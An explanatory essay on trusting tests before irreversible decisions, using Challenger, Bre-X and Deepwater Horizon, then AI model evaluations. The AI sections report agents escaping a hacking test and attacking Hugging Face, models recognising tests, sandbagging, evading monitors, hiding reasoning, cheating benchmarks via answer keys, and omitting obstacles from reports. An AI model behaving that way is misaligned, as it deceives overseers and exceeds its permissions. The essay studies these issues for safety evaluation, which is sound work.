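Dalal and colleagues estimated from the 23 earlier flights with usable records that the chance of an O-ring failure destroying the shuttle was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. Even if the engineers had brought this analysis to the meeting, they could not have proved that the boosters would fail, because it implied that *Challenger* would probably survive. It was a mistake to demand that proof, since a 13% chance of killing the crew is far too high when waiting for warmer weather would remove most of the risk. NASA had already postponed the launch by a day because of crosswinds.

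The estimate deserves some caution because it extends a curve to a temperature 22 degrees below anything in the data, where nobody could be sure that the curve still held. It was also made in hindsight, when the failed part and the relevant variable were known. A statistician working in advance would have had hundreds of parts and many possible causes to choose from. But Thiokol's engineers had already picked out the O-rings and the cold, so the analysis needed no hindsight that evening. The data were available, and someone could have drawn the second graph in a few minutes.

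A ring in the right-hand booster failed, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

#### Damage that counted as success

The O-rings' designers expected that hot gas would never touch them, but the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a partly burned ring. As more flights returned with damage, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable. In 1985, after hot gas got past one ring and damaged its backup, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it six times in a row. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", because each safe return made the next risk seem smaller. In effect, managers counted each of these flights as a pass, even though the damage showed that the seal had not worked as designed.

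IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blames the accident partly on NASA's resistance to calculating probabilities of failure. It quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". The commission that investigated the accident put more weight on poor communication, and concluded that the senior officials who approved the launch would probably have stopped it if they had known about the engineers' objections. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, observes that most later writers have relied on the commission's evidence and mainly added analysis that confirms its view. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for that view than it seems.

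### The Bre-X gold fraud

People at Perkin-Elmer and NASA misread genuine measurements, but somebody at the Canadian company Bre-X Minerals falsified the samples themselves. Bre-X started drilling for gold at Busang, in Indonesian Borneo, in 1993. By February 1997 it was claiming a deposit of about 71 million ounces, or 2,200 tonnes, which would have been one of the largest ever found. The company's market value peaked at around 6 billion Canadian dollars.

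An exploration company drills out long cylinders of rock, called cores, and sends samples to a laboratory to find out how much gold they contain. Companies usually saw each core in half lengthwise, crush one half for the laboratory and store the other, so that anyone who doubts the result can test the stored half. Bre-X crushed almost all of each core and kept only short pieces for reference, so there was no matching half to test.

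The company had a respectable reason for crushing the whole core. Gold in some rocks occurs as scattered coarse grains, so a small sample may contain one by chance or miss them all. Using the whole core instead of half doubles the sample size, which reduces this random error. But it also destroyed the rock that could have been retested, which was the best means of detecting a systematic error.

Somebody then added gold to the crushed rock before it reached the laboratory, which miners call salting. A 10 kg bag of rock with a grade of 3 grams per tonne, which is respectable for a large open mine, contains only 0.03 grams of gold, so 300 grams is enough to salt ten thousand bags. The laboratory correctly measured what was in the bags. A second laboratory testing part of the same crushed sample would have confirmed the result, because that part contained the added gold too. Engineers hired to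 estimate the size of the deposit worked from the same figures, so their calculations could be competent even though none of the gold they estimated existed.

#### How the fraud came out

Nobody could recheck the crushed samples, but the deposit could still be drilled again. In February 1997, the American mining company Freeport-McMoRan agreed to take a share of Busang and build the mine, on condition that it could first examine the deposit. It drilled new holes within a few metres of some of Bre-X's best ones. If the gold had been there, the new cores should have contained roughly similar amounts, but they contained almost none.

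Michael de Guzman, the Bre-X geologist who ran the exploration, fell to his death from a helicopter on 19 March, on his way to discuss the results with Freeport's team. Freeport published its findings a week later, and Bre-X's shares lost most of their value almost immediately. Strathcona Mineral Services, a Toronto consultancy that Bre-X had called in, drilled its own holes and kept control of the cores until they reached the laboratory. It reported in May that there was no deposit worth mining and that the tampering was "without precedent in the history of mining anywhere in the world".

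Freeport and Bre-X's shareholders became committed at different points. Freeport completed its check before spending the money to build a mine. Shareholders could sell until the news broke, but after that they could recover almost nothing. Most of them could not have arranged their own check, because they needed Bre-X's permission to drill. Bre-X controlled both the site and the samples, which put shareholders in a much worse position than buyers whose seller only has an incentive to exaggerate.

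A few independent drill holes would have provided the decisive information at any time. Specialists who examined the gold for Bre-X had also described rounded grains, an earlier warning sign because such grains are typical of river gold and unusual in hard rock. The company had geological explanations for this, and outside experts who visited Busang found its account believable. The fraud may not have been obvious, even with these warnings. In 2007, an Ontario judge acquitted John Felderhof, Bre-X's chief geologist, of insider trading and of approving misleading statements, and did not accept that the warning signs should have revealed the fraud to him.

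The missing half-cores were a better reason for suspicion than the shape of the grains, because noticing them took no knowledge of minerals. Without them, every result depended on trusting whoever had handled the bags, even if everyone at Bre-X was honest. The company's explanation was plausible, so the missing half-cores did not prove fraud, but they alone gave an investor reasonable grounds to ask for independently drilled holes.

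### The Deepwater Horizon pressure test

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* was preparing to leave the Macondo well, which it had drilled for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico. During drilling, the weight of a heavy fluid called mud had held back the oil and gas. The crew had since pumped cement into the bottom of the well to keep them out. It now planned to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, after which the cement would have to hold back the oil and gas by itself.

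The crew first had to find out whether the cement would hold, using a negative pressure test. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock, for example by replacing some of the drilling mud with seawater. They release any remaining pressure at the top, close the valve and watch the pressure gauge. The pressure should stay at zero if the cement is sound. If it rises, something is probably leaking in.

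The drill pipe gave these readings, in pounds per square inch (psi):

| Attempt | Lowest pressure reached | Pressure after closing the pipe |
|---|---|---|
| First | 266 | about 1,260 |
| Second | 0 | at least 773 |
| Third | 0 | 1,400 |

After the first attempt, the crew found fluid leaking past a seal higher up, which could have explained the odd result. They sensibly tightened the seal and tried again, but the pressure still returned.

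#### The explanation and the second gauge

According to survivors, one of the rig's senior crew attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", meaning that heavy mud above the closed seal was pressing down on it and squeezing the fluid below. BP's supervisors on the rig did not simply accept this, and one of them asked for another test, this time on the kill line, a separate narrow pipe that enters the well just below the seal. The crew opened it and watched for half an hour, and almost nothing flowed out. The drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi, but at about eight in the evening they decided that the well had passed.

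The drill pipe and the kill line led to the same fluid, so they should have shown the same pressure. Mud pressing on the seal or a leak would have raised both readings. The 1,400 psi difference meant that one reading was misleading, probably because something was blocking the kill line. The investigators suspected a closed valve or a thick fluid that the crew had pumped into the well earlier that day. Either blockage would have made a zero on the kill line likely whether or not the cement was sound, so the likelihood ratio of that reading was close to 1. But the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe would have been very surprising if the cement was sound.

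The crew had two measures of the same thing and accepted the one that the well passed. They may not have realized they were making a choice. The national commission President Obama appointed to investigate the disaster found that they seemed to assume the well was sealed and to look for a reason why the test was giving strange results. Perkin-Elmer reasoned the same way about its curved stripes, as did the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance when it blamed submarine crews for its torpedoes' failures.

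#### What happened next

Soon after eight o'clock, the crew began pumping seawater into the well to push out the rest of the mud. As the column became lighter, oil and gas started to flow in. The commitment point came later, when gas got past the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on the sea floor. Until then, the crew could still have used the valves to close the well. Pressure readings during that time were again unusual, but the crew apparently did not recognise them as signs of a leak. By the time mud was spilling onto the rig, gas was already above the valves, and the blowout preventer failed to seal the well. The first explosion came at about 9.49 p.m. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

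The decisive readings were on the gauges about two hours before the explosion. The commission found that laboratory tests by Halliburton, the cement supplier, had already suggested weeks earlier that this type of mixture could be unstable. A team had also come to the rig with equipment that uses sound to examine cement, but BP sent the team home on the morning of the explosion without running the test. Some experts considered this a normal decision, since companies often run that test later, and it might not have found the problem.

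The crew were less careless than they look in hindsight. They spent around three hours on the test and repeated it when the results did not make sense. Government rules did not require the test or explain how to interpret it, and BP had not given the crew a written standard for what counted as a pass. Without one, experienced people had to improvise an explanation while working on a well that was about six weeks behind schedule. They could have telephoned BP's engineers in Houston for a second opinion if they had recognised that they needed one.

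A rough calculation suggests that even slight doubt should have stopped them. The rig cost BP about $1 million a day, so five days spent repairing the cement would have cost about $5 million. BP eventually put the total cost of the disaster at about $65 billion. With those figures, going ahead was worthwhile only if the chance of a blowout was below about 1 in 13,000. Nobody on the rig could have known the loss would be so large, but even if they had expected a hundredth of it, the limit would have been about 1 in 130. A reading of 1,400 psi that nobody could properly explain left much more doubt than that.

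## Can test results support irreversible decisions about AI models?

BP had not given the crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* a written standard for passing the pressure test. The leading AI developers do publish thresholds for dangerous abilities, test new models against them, and report the results in a document called a system card. But unlike an oil well, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

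### Which decisions are final?

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible decision about AI, because the developer cannot undo it after the upload. Anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing requests and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see how they use it.

Developers host most of their strongest models instead, so customers send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. The developer can then add a filter, ban a user or switch the model off. It cannot undo harm already done with the model, or take back answers a rival has collected to train its own model. The loss from a mistaken release therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices the mistake.

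Developers make some commitments before releasing a model, because they use new models to write their own software and to help build the next generation. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists ways a model could do lasting damage from inside a company. For example, it could plant hidden weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of later models, and switching it off would not undo that damage.

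### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through long tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

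METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated independently and published its findings the same month. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

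The usual advice to gather more evidence before committing assumes that gathering it is safe. Here, OpenAI committed itself when it started the test, before it had the results. The problem will probably get worse, because more capable models need harder tests with more realistic tools, and both can make an escape more harmful.

OpenAI described its response in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, OpenAI no longer connects the training environments of its most advanced models to the live internet, and keeps several layers of barriers between the two. The report also describes a second escape, on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It can now halt research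 work within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That makes an escape easier to contain, but only once somebody has noticed it, and OpenAI did not notice the July escape until a week after the attack had ended.

### How often do models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. They can also examine the model's internal activity, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

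The OpenAI figures below come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes results from Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception. GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, was OpenAI's most capable public model when it came out in September 2026. The Anthropic figures come from *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026).

| Model and material | Where researchers looked | Share showing recognition |
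|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Apollo's deception and sabotage tests, maximum reasoning effort | Chain of thought | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra in the same tests, lower effort | Chain of thought | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 in Apollo's tests, that lower effort | Chain of thought | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra on replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | Chain of thought | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the same coding tasks | Chain of thought | 2.8% |
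| Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test | Written output | about 9% |
| Anthropic's study of a standard set of programming problems | Internal activity | about 26% |
| Anthropic's study of a test of destructive coding | Internal activity | 16% |
| Anthropic's study of real conversations | Internal activity | under 1% |

The companies can't be ranked from the table because the tasks and methods differ too much. But wherever OpenAI or Apollo compared two models in similar tests, the newer one mentioned testing more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

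Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The best evidence that it can is an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo, which Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. The model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed only the reasoning.

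Other results are more reassuring. On the replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer. Its advantage therefore does not depend on tasks where it wrote that it recognised a test, though it might depend on recognition it left unwritten. Models can also behave better in ordinary use than in tests. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on OpenAI's research, says that models which reasoned more about how people would grade them obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

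A bad result can be misleading too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often noted that its surroundings might be simulated, as they were. If it attacks only when it is right that they are simulated, the results overstate the danger. But AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model that mistakes real systems for simulated ones could be more dangerous in ordinary use.

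### The evaluation differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the gap between a model's behaviour in test-like settings and in ordinary use. If *P*_T is how often it does something in test-like settings and *P*_D is how often it does the same thing in ordinary use, then

evaluation differential = *P*_T − *P*_D.

Both figures have to come from the same tasks, scored by the same rule in each setting. The definition doesn't require the model to be "aware" of anything in a philosophical sense, since the gap matters whatever causes it.

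An average score cannot reveal this gap. Suppose a benchmark takes half its runs from test-like settings and half from settings that resemble ordinary use, and reports one overall score. Model A follows the rules in every test-like run and in none of the others. Model B follows them half the time in both settings. Both models score 50%, but the gap between settings is 100 percentage points for A and zero for B. More runs would only measure the 50% more precisely. Telling the models apart requires separate scores for the two halves, which many benchmarks cannot provide because all their runs resemble tests.

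The paper gives an example in which a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of ordinary use. If the differential is −20 points, the rate in ordinary use is

5% − (−20%) = 25%,

which is two and a half times the limit. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured a differential of −20 points for scheming in a real model. But the claim would fail with any differential beyond −5 points.

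How much recognition would it take to hide that much misbehaviour? Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and behaves in unrecognised tests just as it does in ordinary use. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, then *P*_D = *P*_T / (1 − *a*). A measured rate of 5% would then mean:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour in ordinary use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
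| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 95% | 100% |

If the model recognised 50% of tests, roughly the rate Apollo found for Astra, the true figure would be right at the developer's limit. For the true figure to be 25%, as in the paper's example, the model would have to recognise 80% of tests. That is higher than any of the rates reported above, but models may recognise more tests than they mention.

In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. The same formula gives Astra a rate of only 0.34% in ordinary use if it recognised half of its runs as tests. To hide a rate of 10%, it would have to recognise about 98% of them. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because evaluation awareness was so high and Apollo had only three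 days for testing.

Apollo's caution seems right, because the formula treats recognition as random. If something about the scenario reveals that it is a test, all 10,000 runs share a systematic error. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a badly behaved model would recognise every run and behave well. Any number of clean runs could then multiply the odds in the model's favour by at most ten, the same limit as for a test with a fault probability of 0.1.

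Some conclusions from a test depend more than others on the model behaving the same way in ordinary use. A model that builds a working cyberattack in a test can build one, whatever it does elsewhere. A claim about how often it misbehaves is weaker, because the figure in ordinary use may be higher or lower. A model that stays below some limit in a test may also exceed it in ordinary use, which would make the test's conclusion false. Vishwarupe and colleagues think claims about deception are the most vulnerable, because deceptive behaviour is what a model has most reason to suppress when it recognises a test. They also point out that some tasks exist only as tests, so nobody can measure the same behaviour in ordinary use.

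### When the score misstates the ability

Many release decisions depend on what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a low score is reassuring, and a false pass occurs when a dangerous model scores low.

A model might score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. This doesn't show that Astra chooses to sandbag. OpenAI's own high-level biology tests showed a slight decline from the previous model, while an outside laboratory, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed. That would explain the difference, but so would the simpler possibility that the two sets of tests measured different skills.

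Anthropic had an AI grader read 1,000 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests to look for sandbagging. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports the company's reasoning that a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. He objects that this may stop being true just when models become dangerous. The check is still worth doing because it can catch a model that does mention sandbagging, but finding nothing is weak evidence once a model can control what it writes.

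Testers can also fail to bring out an honest model's full abilities, for example by giving it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. This problem is called weak elicitation. Anthropic found that it undermined confidence in the result of one test of Opus 4.6, which measured how well the model could time rare harmful actions to avoid detection. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes running capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". This is sensible, but the result is an upper bound only for the tools and instructions that OpenAI tried, and someone with better tools might get the model to do more.

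A score can also be too high. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found a way around BrowseComp, a test of research on the web. The model guessed from the oddly specific questions that they came from a benchmark, identified which one, found the answer key and used it. Its answers no longer measured how well it could research an ordinary question. The ability to recognize a test and find its answer key is perhaps more worrying, and BrowseComp was not designed to score it.

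### One model, three measurements

METR measures an AI model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks in June 2026, and that the model broke the rules or exploited loopholes more often than any public model METR had tested.

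The result depended on how METR scored the cheating, as Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed most of the evidence from several of the longest tasks. The top of the resulting interval is nearly 900 times the bottom. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

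Each scoring rule is defensible. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, so counting cheating as a failure is reasonable. But the model might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. More runs would not settle this, because the uncertainty is about how to interpret the runs.

METR still concluded that Sol did not go far beyond other leading models, could not fully automate AI research, and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A range from 11 to over 270 hours could hardly support those conclusions by itself, so they must depend on other evidence and METR's judgement. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 went further, placing Sol below even the lower "High" threshold.

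### Precaution without proof

If nobody can show that a model is below a danger threshold, its developer can treat it as though it were above the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could seriously help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore released the model with the stricter protections its policy required above the threshold.

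OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could use a computer. That year, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it explained the safeguards as a precaution. The change-tracking site ConductAtlas keeps a copy of the wording.

This moves the burden of proof onto whoever claims that the model is safe without extra protection. It is a good rule when the safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm, because a false alarm then causes only some unnecessary refusals and extra work. But the company still depends on tests, because it is releasing the model and has to know whether the safeguards work. Safeguards that run on the developer's servers also offer no protection once the weights are public.

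### Testing before the weights go out

OpenAI faced that harder decision with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In July it had postponed the release to run more safety tests, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Testing the models only as released would have missed the main danger, because other people could retrain them.

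OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company, describes how they trained it to comply with harmful requests, then trained it further on biology tasks with web browsing, and on hacking challenges. The resulting versions performed worse overall than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that had not reached the company's High threshold. The biology version was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would add little to the existing danger.

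This is a much better test for an irreversible decision than an ordinary safety evaluation, because it looks for the worst that somebody could do. Sandbagging is also less likely to spoil it, since the trainers reward the model for succeeding. But OpenAI had only weeks or months, while other people will have years to improve on its methods, using tools that did not exist in 2025. Because the test compares a model with existing open models, each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

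Open-weight models may also behave differently in uses that their developers never tested. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on the same hazardous tasks in forms ranging from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. In one task, somebody asks the robot to put away a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. For one open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it rose from 2% to 80%.

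All of the increase came from the three open-weight models, while the three hosted ones showed no measurable change. This may not hold more widely, because the study covered only six models and eleven tasks, the failures were simulated, and Alt ran every model at low reasoning effort. But in this sample, the tests in chat were least informative about the open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse.

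### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview heavily for its own work and had given limited access to a small group of customers. Anthropic's risk report put the overall risk that the model's own actions would contribute to serious harm at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

To cause this kind of harm, the model has to attempt something harmful and succeed. Anthropic assessed the chance of an attempt from tests, training records and experience with earlier models, and the chance of success from the quality of its monitoring and security.

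Both assessments use tests of how well the model can act covertly, so they are not independent. If they were, the combination would be much stronger than either alone. For example, a 1% chance of an attempt and a 1% chance that it would get past the safeguards would give a combined risk of one in 10,000. But if Mythos Preview had hidden its ability to act covertly, both assessments would be too optimistic, and the true risk could be far higher than that.

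Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model might decide it could not risk getting caught and behave well for many months after release, in which case a clean record would prove little. The company thought this very unlikely for earlier models, because they had limited ability to hide things and would probably have slipped up somewhere. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger step up in ability than previous releases.

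In the report, Anthropic also admits to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think they posed significant safety risks at this level of capability, but called its standard of rigour insufficient for more capable models. Admitting this makes the report more credible, but it also means that the company was relying on processes it knew to be flawed. The limited release fits the company's confidence in those processes better than general access would have.

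Anthropic wrote the report under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

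A serious argument for the change is that if a less careful rival would release a similar model anyway, pausing may prevent little harm and leave the careful company with less influence. But a rival's progress doesn't affect whether Anthropic's own model is safe. The promise was valuable partly because it was inconvenient to keep, and the new rule makes a pause least likely in a close race, when every developer has the strongest reason to cut its testing short.

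### What outsiders found in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for other dangerous technologies, and AI developers have begun to do the same. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic understanding of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

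Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the safety case as unusually explicit and notes that the review was possible only because the company had published it. But the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini. The safety case also did not define "severe harm" or make clear which Google staff and systems "internal deployment" covered.

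The reviewers' most important objection is to the safety case's assumption that a human employee under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and that an AI model would therefore need exceptional stealth to do so. They offered two counterexamples in which nobody involved was trying to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

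The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion, but the CrowdStrike loss meets it. Both losses were accidents, but they are still relevant to a safety case about deliberate sabotage, because if a careless change can get through ordinary controls and do that much damage, a deliberate one could too.

A model with enough stealth might also deliberately fail the tests of stealth, so the results are most trustworthy for models that are clearly too weak to do this. The evidence will go out of date, because developers want to improve some of the underlying abilities. The reviewers point out, for example, that a model is more useful when it understands its own situation. They recommend that a safety case explain what behaviour would invalidate it.

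Some of these gaps are common across the industry. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) review the literature and conclude that developers' safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later, starting with a limited number of organisations. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking ability.

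In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI based the case for release on better behaviour and stronger protection. Astra resisted misuse and stayed within its permissions better than Sol. One test used extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after the Hugging Face incident and did not train Astra on copies of it, but warned that a result of zero did not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. In a separate test of less serious warnings, Astra bypassed 19% of them and Sol bypassed 64%.

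OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, but according to the same overview, this monitoring has become less reliable. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to write incriminating things in it. This also weakens the comparison on the replayed coding tasks, where OpenAI read the chain of thought to judge misbehaviour. Some of the 53% drop in serious flags could be due to Astra writing less about what it is doing. OpenAI replies that many highly destructive actions would be obvious even without the chain of thought. That seems fair for a deleted database, but not for subtly poor safety research.

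Holding Astra back would also have had a downside, since defenders can use the same abilities. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave a specialised version to a small group of vetted customers in November. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as highly severe. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. OpenAI also said that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. These results are an equally good reason to give defenders early access and to withhold the weights from the public.

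Test results can also stop a release. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is some evidence that the company's test results influence its release decisions.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. It was the first model OpenAI released to the public after judging that it had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz reports that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and was better at evading monitors in some tests. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at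 recognising them. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also stresses the benefits to customers. On one test of professional work, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run.

Mowshowitz's argument is strong against treating equal scores as equal safety, but weaker against a hosted release, because OpenAI can watch how people use the model and withdraw it. The same evidence would fall far short of justifying publishing the model's weights. Even for a hosted model, the case for release depends on noticing trouble early, so the decline in monitoring matters more than any single test score.

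A day before that release, OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which Apollo Research, METR and two other groups examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. This should give them more time and access than Apollo's three days with Astra. OpenAI still provides the access, so the arrangement will be most convincing if the assessors publish something the company did not want published.

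### Would an AI model check first?

Companies increasingly let AI models make decisions on their own, so it also matters whether a model looks for safety evidence before acting. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) put four models in charge of simulated launches in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. In each of 900 scenarios, the model could inspect the safety evidence or launch immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing.

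Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. All four inspected more often when a problem would be more severe, and o3's inspection rate rose from 15% to 89%. The probability of a problem had much less influence. Raising it from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by only 13 to 21 percentage points for the three models that had room to increase, although the models cited expected value in nearly all their explanations.

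A simple calculation suggests that probability should have affected the models' decisions more. If a problem always made the launch fail, and inspecting always prevented this, an inspection would save an average of 15 points when the chance of a problem was 10%, and 105 points when it was 70%. Each inspection deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. A model trying to maximise its points would inspect at only the two smallest deductions when the chance was 10%, and at all four when it was 70%. The models' strong response to severity is easier to defend. Severity did not change the points, so the models may have been giving weight to harm that the score left out.

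Losing points was the main deterrent to inspecting. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when there was no penalty for it and nothing else was at stake. With a 60-point penalty, the inspection rate fell to 72% for Opus and 18% for o3. After inspecting, the models halted the launch in 88% to 100% of the cases that required it.

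## How can the reliability of a test be measured before a decision depends on it?

Inspecting the evidence before a launch is worthwhile only if the evidence is reliable. People who can't recheck the item they must decide about can often try the test on other items whose condition they already know. This lets them measure the fault probability *f* instead of guessing it.

### Planting known defects

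A seeded fault is a defect that someone plants on purpose to see whether a test finds it. Suppose *f* is 0.5 in the running example, so the owner would hold back after a pass. The owner now tests an item known to be defective with the same instrument. If the instrument fails this item, it can't be the kind that passes everything, so the original pass counts in full and committing is worth +0.74. If it passes the item, there is a 93% chance that the instrument is broken, and the owner holds back. The instrument has about a 39% chance of failing the defective item, so this single trial raises the expected value of the decision from 0 to 0.29 without retesting the original item.

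Software engineers seed a program with faults to estimate how many real ones remain after testing. Suppose an engineer secretly adds 20 faults, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 real faults. If real and seeded faults are equally easy to find, the testers have found three-quarters of each. The program therefore started with about 30/0.75 = 40 real faults, and 10 remain. But 20 seeded faults is a small sample. Finding 15 of them is compatible with a detection rate from about 51% to 91%, which would leave between 3 and 29 real faults.

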